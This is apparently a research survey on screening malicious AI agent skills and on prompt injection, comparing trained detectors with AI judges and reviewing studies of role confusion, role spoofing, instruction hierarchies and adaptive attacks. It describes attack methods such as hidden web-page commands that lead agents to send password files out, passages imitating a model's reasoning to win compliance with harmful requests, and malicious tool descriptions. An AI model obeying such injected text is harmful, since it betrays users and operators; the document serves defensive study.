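The ClawHub data show how often scanners disagree but not which scanner is right, because an AI model supplied nearly all the verdicts. Measuring recall and false-positive rates requires skills whose labels rest on better evidence. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,740 such skills from public datasets for *MaliciousSkillBench*. They excluded ClawHub's verdicts because those came from automated tools.

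### What the benchmark contains

Wang and colleagues started with 13 datasets and found usable malicious skills in 11. The datasets contained skills copied from one another, and removing duplicates cut 8,414 malicious records to 7,539 distinct texts. They also removed 34 texts that were labelled malicious in some records and harmless in others, which left 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 harmless ones.

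Only about 13% of the malicious records in MaliciousSkillBench came from real attacks. Researchers made most of the rest, usually by inserting something harmful into a legitimate skill. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a similar name, is the largest source. Guo and colleagues collected 703 real malicious skills and had a language model write thousands more, each with a name, description and layout taken from a popular legitimate skill. They ran every candidate in an isolated container and kept the 3,214 that showed signs of the intended attack. Two researchers then checked 300 of these by hand and agreed with all the labels. These skills are a reasonable test of whether detectors can catch attacks that imitate legitimate skills, since much of each file is ordinary documentation.

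The harmless skills are less varied. Nearly three quarters of them come from one dataset, SkillTrustBench, which turns out to matter a great deal.

### Unseen families and unseen sources

A trained detector learns from labelled examples, so researchers have to test it on skills it wasn't trained on. Many malicious skills are variations on one another, so the simplest method, dividing the collection at random, puts some variants in the training set and others in the test set. A detector could then score well by recognising near-copies.

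To prevent this, Wang and colleagues sorted the malicious skills into structural families. A program replaced details such as names, web addresses and file paths with placeholders, then compared the wording and layout of what remained. It grouped skills whose similarity was above a fixed level. One family includes two skills for summarising YouTube videos that list the same steps in the same order, though one has an extra block of prerequisites. The benchmark has 4,575 families, most with only one member. Skills in the same family have a similar structure, but they may carry different attacks or come from different people.

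In the unseen-family test, no malicious family appears in both the training and test sets, but the harmless skills in both sets come from the same sources. The test therefore measures whether a detector can distinguish new attacks from familiar kinds of harmless skills.

The unseen-source test holds back three whole datasets from training. Each has its own writing style, way of making attacks and labelling rules, which the detector therefore has no chance to learn. A registry faces much the same problem when it adopts a detector trained on other people's data.

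Wang and colleagues tried both tests on a simple classifier that counts the words and two-word phrases in a skill, gives each a weight learned from the training examples, and flags the skill if the weighted total is high enough. It wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless skills after a random split, 8.7% with unseen families, and 62.4% with unseen sources. Recall stayed at about 95% throughout. One harmless skill, for handling events in the website builder Wix, was in both the random and the unseen-source test sets. The classifier passed it when the training set included other skills from the same source and flagged the same text when the training set didn't.

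Two separate tests are needed because a detector can catch new attacks well and still wrongly flag unfamiliar harmless skills, which a single combined score would hide. The unseen-source test is the less precise of the two because it changes the writing style, the attacks and the mix of labels at once, so it can't show which change caused a failure. Its 545 harmless skills also come from only two sources, with 455 from one of them.

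### How SkillScreen scores a skill

*SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, October 2026) trains a small language model to detect malicious skills. It treats detection as natural language inference, a standard task in which a model decides whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Here the first text is the skill's `SKILL.md` file and the second is always "This AI agent skill is malicious."

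For each skill the model produces three numbers: z_e for support, z_c for contradiction and z_n for neither. The skill's score is

s = exp(z_e) / (exp(z_c) + exp(z_e) + exp(z_n))

which is always between 0 and 1. If the three numbers are 2, 0 and −1, the score is 7.39 / (1 + 7.39 + 0.37), or 0.84. By default, SkillScreen flags any skill that scores at least 0.5.

The model is small by current standards, with about two billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues adjusted only 2.2 million of them, using 6,814 labelled skills. Before training, the model found 4% of the malicious skills. When they trained it with an unrelated sentence in place of the one about malice, it worked about equally well at the default threshold. SkillScreen's ability therefore comes mostly from the labelled examples and hardly at all from the meaning of the sentence.

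A registry can miss fewer attacks by lowering the score at which it flags a skill. To reach 99% recall on the data they used to set this threshold, Huang and colleagues had to flag skills with scores as low as 0.01 or 0.02, and many harmless skills also score that high.

### Results on both tests

Huang and colleagues compared SkillScreen with a word-count classifier built like Wang's, with SkillSpector's fixed rules, and with several AI judges. The strongest of these judges was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

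| Detector | Unseen families: recall | Unseen families: false-positive rate | Unseen sources: recall | Unseen sources: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 97.3% | 36.0% |
| Word-count classifier | 94.6% | 8.9% | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.5, no examples | 72.1% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5, eight examples | 87.9% | 2.5% | 60.4% | 2.2% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 10.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

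SkillScreen found nearly all the attacks from unseen families and raised about a third as many false alarms as the word-count classifier. Unlike Cisco's phrase rules, it doesn't depend on exact wording. When Huang and colleagues had another model reword every sentence in 200 malicious skills, SkillScreen's recall changed by at most about one percentage point.

On unseen sources, SkillScreen still found the attacks, but it wrongly flagged more than a third of the benign skills. The false positive rate of a third trained detector, based on a different language model, rose from 4.1% to 54.8%, so the problem isn't limited to SkillScreen.

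SkillSpector's rules found very little in either test, though both tests gave it only the instruction file, without any scripts. Wang and colleagues, who used slightly different settings, found that the rules missed all 839 malicious skills from unseen sources. SkillSpector flagged far more on ClawHub, where it also used a language model. Of the other two scanners Wang and colleagues tried, Cisco's found 2.5% of the malicious skills. SkillFortify found 25% but also flagged half of the harmless ones.

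### The same template with different commands

One of the unseen sources, SkillFortifyBench, consists of very short skills generated from a template. The test includes 90 harmless and 90 malicious ones, which differ only in their commands. One harmless skill reports the free disk space and the operating system version. The malicious skill made from the same template deletes log files and loosens the permissions on a folder.

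Huang and colleagues trained SkillScreen five times from different random starting points, and all five versions flagged all 180 skills. The harmless disk-space skill scored above 0.999 out of 1. GPT-5.5, which read the commands, gave that skill a 0.01 probability of being malicious and flagged none of the 90 harmless skills.

SkillScreen gave the same verdict whatever the commands were, so it must have been responding to something all 180 skills share, such as their length, their layout or a comment that names the benchmark. The training data may explain why it treated such features as signs of malice. About 97% of the harmless training skills for this test came from SkillTrustBench, while the malicious ones were far more numerous and came from many sources. A detector trained on such data can do well by learning what SkillTrustBench's harmless skills look like and flagging anything else.

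The word-count classifier raised fewer false alarms on harmless template skills when it had trained on similar ones. It wrongly flagged 47 of the 90 when the training set had none like them. When a random split put some template skills in the training set, it flagged none of the 14 in the test set.

The template skills are artificial, and a real registry would contain few files like them. Without them, SkillScreen's false-positive rate on unseen sources falls from 36% to about 23%. The remaining 455 harmless skills all come from the other source and are mostly about security tools. GPT-5.5 flagged 1.1% of them.

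Other detectors also have difficulty with security tools. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) scored 138,133 real skills with a static analyser and read the highest-scoring ones. Most were legitimate programs for jobs such as virus scanning and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). They scored high because they need the dangerous constructs that the analyser looks for. SkillScreen's mistakes are harder to explain, because the security skills it flagged contained words like "token" and "credential" no more often than the ones it passed.

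### What the AI judges missed

GPT-5.5 received a definition of malicious behaviour, a list of legitimate activities that can look similar, and a warning that the skill's text was untrusted. It then returned a verdict and a probability. It had no training on the benchmark, so neither set of skills was more familiar to it. Its recall still fell from 72.1% on the unseen-family test to 42.8% on the unseen-source test, probably because the two tests contain different attacks. A dataset called SkillHarm supplies 728 of the 839 malicious skills in the unseen-source test, and GPT-5.5 missed 83% of the SkillHarm skills in the unseen-family test.

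Giving GPT-5.5 eight labelled examples cut the share of SkillHarm skills it missed in the unseen-family test from 83% to 3%. This suggests that the model could identify what these skills did but hadn't classified it as malicious. In the unseen-source test, where the examples had to come from other sources, recall rose only to 60.4%. Letting the model reason at length before answering didn't help in either test.

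Of the 419 malicious skills that GPT-5.5 missed in the unseen-family test, SkillScreen caught 346 in all five versions. One of these required the agent to run a "warm-up" script without asking the user for confirmation. GPT-5.5 judges skills by their meaning, so it probably missed this one because it imitates legitimate skills, some of which do the same.

GPT-5.5 caught 9 of the 42 malicious skills that every version of SkillScreen missed. One was presented as a token-saving tool but refused every user request. GPT-5.5 gave it a 0.92 probability of being malicious, while SkillScreen gave it a score of 0.20. Several others among the 42 look like ordinary tools, with no clear sign of harm in the instruction file. Their labels may depend on bundled code that neither detector received.

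SkillScreen's advantage may be partly specific to the benchmark. A single pipeline generated most of the skills in Guo's dataset, and SkillScreen may have learned that pipeline's stylistic patterns, even though the families in the test were new. It missed 3% of the 967 test skills from that dataset, but 27% of 61 skills from a collection of real attacks and 73% of nine from another. Wang and colleagues had tested for a cruder version of this problem by removing leftover markers, such as lines showing where the original skill began, from 1,771 files. The word-count classifier did almost as well without them, but this check can't rule out subtler stylistic patterns.

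AI judges can also do better than GPT-5.5 did here. Yang and colleagues tested several detectors on a different collection, and the best, a language-model detector called skill-vetter, found 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of harmless ones. Every detector that used a language model beat every one that used only fixed rules on a score that combines recall with the accuracy of alarms. Because the collections differ, these figures don't show that skill-vetter is better than GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt, but they do show that an AI judge's recall depends on more than the model. Newer models may also find more, since the version of GPT-5.5 in Huang's test dates from April 2026.

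Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. GPT-5.5 and the other large model that Huang and colleagues tested cost between $4.30 and $8.80 per thousand skills, so judging all 1.6 million skills on SkillsMP would cost roughly $7,000 to $14,000. SkillScreen scores a thousand skills in about four and a half minutes on part of one graphics processor, and would take about five days to score all 1.6 million.

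### Thirty malicious skills in ten thousand

More than three quarters of the skills in the unseen-family test are malicious. In real registries the share is probably closer to 0.3%, going by ESET's figures. *MalSkills* confirmed 400 malicious skills in a collection of 150,108, a similar share, although its detector will have missed some.

Suppose a registry receives 10,000 new skills and 30 of them are malicious. The registry wants to catch nearly all 30, so it sets SkillScreen's threshold for 99% recall. In the unseen-family test, 99% recall came with a false-positive rate of 22.6%.

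- Malicious skills flagged: 0.99 × 30 = 29.7
- Harmless skills flagged: 0.226 × 9,970 = about 2,253
- Share of alarms that are real: 29.7 / 2,283 = 1.3%

There are about 76 false alarms for every real one. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take 190 hours. At the same threshold, about 94% of the alarms on the test set would be real, because most of the skills there are malicious.

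If the registry's harmless skills differ from SkillScreen's training data as much as those in the unseen-source test, SkillScreen's false-positive rate at 99% recall would be 50.5%. It would then flag about 5,035 harmless skills, or 170 for every malicious one, and the registry would have to review about half of the skills it receives.

Even 50.5% is a little optimistic, because Huang and colleagues calculated it using the threshold that worked best on the test skills themselves. A registry has to choose its threshold in advance, using skills that are already labeled. When Huang and colleagues did this, they expected a false-positive rate of 8% to 11% based on the labeled skills, but got 56% to 64% on skills from unseen sources. A registry that doesn't first label some of its own benign skills may also get far more false positives than it expects.

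Other settings give very different workloads for the same 10,000 skills.

| Detector and test | Malicious skills found, of 30 | Harmless skills flagged | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen, default threshold, unseen families | 29 | 329 | 1 in 12 |
| SkillScreen, 99% recall, unseen families | 30 | 2,253 | 1 in 77 |
| SkillScreen, default threshold, unseen sources | 29 | 3,589 | 1 in 124 |
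| SkillScreen, 99% recall, unseen sources | 30 | 5,035 | 1 in 171 |
| GPT-5.5, no examples, unseen families | 22 | 70 | 1 in 4 |
| GPT-5.5, no examples, unseen sources | 13 | 90 | 1 in 8 |

One person could check GPT-5.5's alarms in a day, but between 8 and 17 malicious skills would get through. Its 0.7% false-positive rate is also uncertain because it comes from only three false alarms on 447 harmless skills. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 2%, which would mean about 200 false alarms here.

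Lowering the threshold at which GPT-5.5 flags a skill doesn't solve this. The model gave its probabilities in coarse steps, so no threshold caught the last few attacks without also flagging most of the harmless skills. At 99% recall, it would have flagged 91% of the harmless skills in the unseen-family test and all of them in the unseen-source test. Averaging its answers over several runs might give finer scores, though Huang and colleagues didn't try this.

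Huang and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.5 checked only what SkillScreen flags. The false-positive rate in the unseen-family test fell to 0.6%, but recall fell to 71.8%, because GPT-5.5 dismissed the same attacks that it misses on its own. A second detector can safely remove false alarms only if it recognises the attacks that the first one found.

### The limit on judging by text alone

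Better training data would probably reduce SkillScreen's false alarms, and a better model might find some of what GPT-5.5 missed. But any detector that gets only the text is limited by how much malicious texts differ from harmless ones.

Let H(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen harmless skill has the text x, and M(x) the same probability for a malicious skill. The total variation distance between the two is

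TV = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

where the sum covers every possible text. It is 0 if the two groups have the same texts in the same proportions, and 1 if no text ever occurs in both.

Now take any detector, and let d(x) be the probability that it flags text x. Its recall is the sum of d(x)M(x) over all texts, and its false-positive rate is the sum of d(x)H(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

recall − false-positive rate = Σ d(x) [M(x) − H(x)]

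Texts that are more common among malicious skills add to this sum, and texts that are more common among harmless skills reduce it. The sum is therefore largest if the detector always flags the former and never flags the latter. What remains is the total of the positive differences. Since M and H each add up to 1, the positive and negative differences must cancel out, so the positive ones make up exactly half of the absolute total. That half is the total variation distance, and therefore

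recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV

A small example may help. Suppose skills can have only three texts.

| Text | Share of harmless skills | Share of malicious skills | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| B | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| C | 10% | 25% | +15 points |

The distance is 0.15. A detector that flags only text C has a recall of 25% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a gap of 15 points. If it also flags B, recall rises to 60% and the false-positive rate to 50%, so the gap shrinks to 10 points. No other choice of texts gives a gap larger than 15 points.

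Researchers worked out this limit for telling AI-written text from human writing, but the same mathematics applies here. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used such a bound to argue that detection becomes impossible as AI text approaches human text, and showed that in some cases a detector can reach the bound exactly. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) calculates that if the distance between AI and human writing is 0.05 and a university accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays. If the distance between honest and malicious skills were also 0.05, a registry that limited false alarms to ten per 10,000 honest skills, a rate of 0.1%, could catch at most 5.1% of attacks.

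When malicious and harmless texts are identical in distribution, the distance is zero and recall can't exceed the false-positive rate. A detector that flags 90% of malicious skills will also flag 90% of harmless ones, so its alarms don't help distinguish them, and using a more intelligent model wouldn't change that. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the detector "every possible advantage", including exact knowledge of both distributions, and finds that it does no better than a coin toss when the two kinds of text are equally common.

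Four of the records that Wang and colleagues removed contain the same spreadsheet skill, word for word. The skill's source labels two of the records harmless and two malicious, apparently because the labels describe the test situation around the skill. A detector that reads the skill has no basis for treating the four differently. The sentence "Always call get_schema first" is a similar case.

### What the limit leaves open

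A detector can fall far below the limit, and the template skills are the clearest example. Their commands always differ between the two groups, so no text appears in both, the distance is 1, and a perfect detector is possible. SkillScreen still flagged all of them because of its training data, so the gap between its recall and false-positive rate was zero.

The benchmark as a whole isn't close to the worst case either, because its malicious skills contain plenty of traces that distinguish them from harmless ones. SkillScreen's gap in the unseen-family test was about 92 points, so the distance between those malicious and harmless texts must be roughly 0.92 or more.

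Real attackers have left traces too. Of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, 86% used the same trick of claiming to need a fake program. But such collections contain only skills that someone noticed. The best imitations are the most likely to be missing, so these figures probably make attackers look clumsier than they are.

If a malicious skill has exactly the same text as an honest one, the text has the same effect on the agent. Any extra harm has to come from somewhere else, such as a bundled script, a remote server or the situation in which someone uses the skill. For example, Chen and colleagues' analyser found none of the 11 skills that destroyed a user's data by deleting files, because honest clean-up skills use the same commands. The difference is in which files the skill deletes and whether the user wanted to keep them.

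A judge that receives such facts isn't bound by the limit for text alone. The same inequality holds, but x now stands for the text plus everything else the judge receives, and honest and malicious skills may differ much more on that fuller record. Extra information can't make the best possible detector worse, as *Who Wrote This?* points out about longer texts, but a real detector may use it badly.

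The most obvious thing to add is the rest of the package. *MalSkills* describes a skill that looks like a tool for diagnosing connection problems. Its instructions, settings file and script each seem reasonable, and it becomes clear that the skill steals a password only when someone reads all three together. Huang and colleagues also trained a version of SkillScreen on whole packages. It reached 99.0% recall with a false-positive rate of 0.33%, which would mean about 33 false alarms instead of 2,253 in the 10,000-skill example. However, all of its training and test packages came from SkillTrustBench, so this result doesn't show how well it would do on packages from other sources.

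Information about the publisher can help even when each skill looks nearly normal. Two accounts had published 81% of the real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues found. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) explains why judging many texts from one source together helps. Small differences add up, so the distance between the two groups grows towards 1 as more texts are collected, unless the distance for a single text is zero. In the three-text example, flagging text C gave a gap of only 15 points between the shares of malicious and honest skills flagged. Suppose instead that each publisher has 20 skills, chosen independently, and the registry flags any publisher with at least four copies of text C. It would catch about 77% of malicious publishers and wrongly flag about 13% of honest ones, a gap of 64 points. An attacker can avoid this by opening a new account for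 every skill, although a registry can also consider how new an account is.

Outside facts are useful only if the attacker can't easily supply them. A skill can claim to come from a well-known company, and an AI judge may believe it, since language models tend to judge where a text comes from partly by its style. The registry's record of who uploaded the file, and when, is harder to fake, but it wouldn't have exposed a trusted contributor like Jia Tan.

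## How a language model mistakes the style of a text for its source

A registry can look up who uploaded a skill, but the model that reads the skill has only the text in its context. Software labels that text to show where each part came from, but experiments published in 2026 found that models often judge the source by how the text sounds instead. A model that relied on the labels could easily ignore a stranger's command in a web page, however natural it sounded.

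### Role tags and the instruction hierarchy

A chatbot user sees separate messages, but the model gets one continuous string containing the developer's instructions, the user's messages, tool results and the model's own earlier output. Software inserts role tags to mark where each part begins and ends and whether it came from the system, the user, a tool or the model. Reasoning models have separate tags for their private reasoning and their final answers. An outsider normally can't add a real tag, because the software converts a typed one into ordinary text.

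Role tags also mark how much authority a text has. Model developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions prevail when two sources conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) formally sets out OpenAI's version, which ranks the system highest, followed by the developer, the user and tools.

Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the highest rank. Then

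Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system message requires answers in English, the user asks for a one-sentence summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to answer only in French. A one-sentence answer in English meets both the system message's requirement and the user's request. No answer can also follow the page's instruction, so the model should ignore it.

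This rule discards an instruction only if it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. "Always call `get_schema` first" rarely conflicts with a user's request, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would still call `get_schema`, whatever it does.

### Measuring which role a model perceives

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured which role a model internally assigns to a text. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The paper used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the token's role from those numbers.

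Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for such a probe. Text in user tags usually also sounds like a user, so the probe could learn to recognise either. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of web text and put each one inside five different sets of tags. The wording was identical in all five versions, so the probe could learn only what the tags did to the hidden state. For a token with hidden state h, its reasoning score is

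P(reasoning | h)

which is the probability, according to the probe, that the token is inside reasoning tags. There are similar scores for the other roles.

They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Tags on the conversation | Average score of the model's reasoning as "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
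| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's messages scored 3% as reasoning and the model's answers 5%, so the probe worked on real dialogue. But removing the tags or replacing them with false ones made almost no difference. Even when everything was inside user tags, the reasoning scored only 2% as user text.

The probe had learned nothing about style, so its high scores suggest that a reasoning style and a reasoning tag have much the same effect inside the model. The result without tags is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe has to divide 100% among the roles and has no "none" option. This limitation doesn't explain the last row, where "user" was available and correct.

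Because one conversation isn't much evidence, Ye and colleagues ran a similar test on 200 conversations with four models: gpt-oss-20b, the larger gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They put users' messages inside tool tags, as happens when a web page contains a command. The messages still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output. With correct tags they had scored 84% to nearly 100% as user text, so the tags had some effect, but much less than the style did. Ye and colleagues call this mistake role confusion.

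### Removing the style

Ye and colleagues tested whether role confusion makes an attack work, which probe scores alone can't show. They used an attack that combines a harmful request with a passage resembling the model's own reasoning. A model normally acts on its earlier conclusions without checking them again, so it should also fail to check a passage that it mistakes for its own reasoning.

The attack was tested on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5, using 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of the requests without the added passage and about 60% on average with it. The GPT-5 models complied least often, with 17% to 52% of the requests. Three models from other companies, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2, complied with 74% to 92%.

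Ye and colleagues then had another language model rewrite each passage in ordinary prose while keeping its argument. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the passages' average reasoning score fell from 79% to 29%. In a finer test on the same model, changing only the sentence structure lowered attack success to 26%, and replacing one common phrase lowered it to 42%.

Passages with an absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). The models therefore don't seem to have been affected by how good the argument was, so the rewriting probably didn't have its effect by making the argument less persuasive. The rewriting may have changed something else that matters, but it is still the study's best evidence that style causes the failure.

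### A thousand attempts at data theft

In the attack on harmful requests, the user is the attacker. A malicious configuration is closer to the study's other main experiment, in which a third party's text reaches an agent through a tool. Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of passwords to an outside server.

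Ye and colleagues used the same command in all 1,000 trials and varied only the text around it, in 212 ways, some of which made the command look more like a message from the user. Before the model produced any output, they measured how strongly the command itself registered as user text. When they grouped the trials by this score, the agent tried to send the file in 2% of trials in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest.

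The score still predicted success after Ye and colleagues controlled for the role the surrounding text claimed. This suggests that the correlation doesn't arise only because text claiming to come from the user works better for some unrelated reason. But the result comes from one small model, one command and ten Wikipedia articles, and the surrounding text could affect both the score and whether the agent obeyed without one causing the other.

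### Tests on newer models

All the models in the study date from 2025. In an extended write-up last updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist the attack that imitates reasoning. They think the models have learned to give less weight to text that sounds like reasoning, including their own, and still don't identify its source correctly. If so, the models would lose some of the benefit of reasoning, because they would rely less on their own conclusions.

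*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attack text imitated the style of a user's message and the formatting around one. To separate role confusion from ordinary refusals, the researchers compared how often a model carried out a malicious task when the real user asked for it and when the request arrived in a tool's output. Claude Opus 5 complied 28.6% of the time when the user asked and 29.7% when the request was in the tool's output. It refused most of the tasks, but the source of the request made no real difference. When the tasks were harmless, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

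Edelman and colleagues let the attacker put any text into the tool's output, whereas some real tools filter what they return. Their results also show that a model can be fairly good at ignoring style and still get the source wrong. They asked models whether a snippet had come from a tool, using conversations in which either the content or the formatting was misleading. Misleading formatting fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content.

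A text's position also affects how a model treats it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and changed only how each one was delivered. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the earlier one in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, the range fell to 23% to 63%. Ye and colleagues had found a similar effect inside gpt-oss-20b. Untagged text at the very start of the context registered as system text, while a genuine system message placed later hardly did.

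### Evidence that tags do matter

Other experiments have found large effects from changing only the tag. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models the same wrong statement, word for word, either within their own reasoning or under another role. One such statement was a faulty multiplication. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, moving the statement to an outside role made the models significantly more likely, by 23 to 93 percentage points, to point out the error. If style completely overrode tags, changing the tag should have had very little effect.

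The two studies can be partly reconciled. Gpt-oss-20b, the model Ye and colleagues relied on most, was one of the two exceptions, and no tag had a significant effect on it. Each combination also had only 30 examples. Nobody was trying to fool the models in Chen's experiment, whereas an attacker chooses text whose style conflicts with its tag.

A model that obeys the wrong source may have misidentified the source, as Ye and colleagues argue, or it may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found a counterexample to Ye and colleagues' view in direct conflicts between system and user instructions. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system in only 10% of conflicts, yet its hidden states contained a readable signal about how the conflict would be resolved. Better source identification wouldn't necessarily fix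 a model like that.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested an adapted role probe on two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. The probe ranked successful attacks above harmless texts about 80% of the time on both models. It ranked failed attacks above harmless texts 63% of the time on Qwen and 76% on Gemma. This fits the idea that an attack works better if the model gives the text the wrong role. But Gupta and Tembey also cite research on a small Qwen model that explicitly recognised the risk and still failed to act defensively in 47% of the cases where a probe detected an injection. Role confusion is probably one of several causes of prompt injection.

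### Training models to respect the hierarchy

The best evidence against pessimism comes from OpenAI, where Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks in which a lower-ranked message tries to override a higher-ranked one. One task forbids the model to say a certain word, while another language model keeps writing new messages to get it to say the word. A short program checks each response, so the trained model can't earn a reward by exploiting a lenient judge.

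Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, the share the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%, though it had never trained on that kind of task. As a side effect, users' preference scores fell slightly, but science and mathematics scores stayed about the same.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them revise their attempts.

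| Model | Tasks on which attackers succeeded | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 |
| After training, with a second check by the same model | 7.1% | 43 |

Training therefore made attacks less successful even though people tried harder. But when Guo and colleagues trained another model to beat the improved one, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

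These gains don't show whether the model has learned to recognise sources or has just seen more kinds of attack. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) raised this question about such training in general in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. Edelman and colleagues tested it on a small scale by training Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content. The model then handled new examples very well but remained vulnerable to most false formatting. Training it on false formatting gave no protection against misleading content. A model that had learned to read the real tags should have resisted both.

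### What adaptive testing has found

A fixed test uses the same attack texts on every model, so developers can train against them. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees what fails and tries again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compared the two on 1,024 web-browsing tasks. The fixed attack texts succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. With up to 64 adaptive attempts per task, the success rate was 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against five other models. Attacks on Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 succeeded much less often, at 8% and 29%, when the attacker wanted the model to change something rather than give a false answer.

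Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. By mid-2025, fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models. That autumn, adaptive attacks raised success rates against twelve defences from nearly 0% to over 90%. By autumn 2026, attacks people had devised in a public competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

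Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this meant the problem was solved. They gave their automated attacker harmless goals, such as getting an agent that was booking a tutoring session to record someone's vital signs. A model can refuse to send passwords to a stranger because it recognises theft, but to refuse a harmless action it has to notice that the instruction came from a source with no authority. The attacker still succeeded reliably, even against models that had done well on public tests, and stronger attackers did better. Google's models ran without their external safeguards, so the results apply to the models and not to Google's finished products.

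The adaptive results are more relevant to configurations, because the publisher of a malicious skill can test it on widely available models before uploading it, and the registry then delivers the same text to everyone who installs it.

### What this suggests about tool descriptions

Ye and colleagues tested user messages and web pages, not tool descriptions. A malicious description may work partly because it sounds like an instruction from the user or the developer, but tool descriptions differ from web pages in an important way.

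A model makes a mistake if it obeys a command in a web page, because the command has a low-ranking tag, but a tool description often has a high-ranking one. Guo and colleagues list tool definitions among the normal contents of the system message, and Anthropic's interface also puts them in the system prompt. A model that read every tag correctly would therefore give a stranger's description more authority than the user's request. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues more generally that correct labelling is a security requirement, because training teaches models to give more weight to whatever has a privileged tag.

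A model also couldn't tell whether a skill is malicious from the route by which it arrived, even if it knew that route perfectly. Users install skills so that the agent will follow them, and legitimate and malicious skills reach the model in the same way.

Laddha and colleagues provide the nearest direct evidence. In their experiment, a project's configuration file shared the system message with the operator's policy. When the two conflicted, the models followed the instruction that came second only 11% to 36% of the time. Tool definitions come first in Anthropic's template, so a tool description might sometimes prevail over a later rule. But this is a guess about Claude, because Laddha and colleagues tested only Qwen and gpt-oss models, on harmless conflicts such as how to name a field. Users may not find out about such conflicts, since the models mentioned or hedged a conflict between two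 instructions in at most 3% of replies.

Researchers could test how much style matters by writing one harmless instruction, such as calling `get_schema` first, both as neutral documentation and as a direct request. They would place each version in a tool definition, a tool result and a user message, keep its position as constant as the format allows, and measure the role scores and how often several models comply. Moving strangers' descriptions to a lower-ranked role would help if compliance depends mainly on the tag, but new labels would do little if it depends mainly on style.

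### What this suggests about AI judges

The study didn't test AI judges either. Unlike an agent, a judge should assess the instructions in a file without following any of them. Role confusion could still make it follow those instructions or trust the file's official-sounding prose. Either mistake could contribute to judges missing attacks, though GPT-5.5's misses on MaliciousSkillBench probably had more to do with what it counts as malicious.

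Edelman and colleagues found some evidence that a file can influence its own assessment. They asked models which source had written each part of a conversation. For ordinary attacks, the answers reliably showed whether the attack had fooled the model. But when the attack text was also written to mislead this check, Gemma 4 misattributed almost none of the injected text and Qwen3.5 only a quarter of it, so the check missed most of the attacks.

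A probe on the hidden states worked much better. It separated clean conversations from attacks almost perfectly, including attacks that had led the models to answer wrongly. It would be of little use against imitation, though, because it detects tool output that the model mistakes for user text, and a malicious skill that reads like a normal skill can work without being mistaken for another kind of text.

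Two results also give reasons for optimism about AI judges. In Chen's experiment, models criticised a statement more readily when it came from outside, which is how a judge receives a file. In OpenAI's test, the second check by the same model stopped some attacks, even though the attackers could adapt to it.

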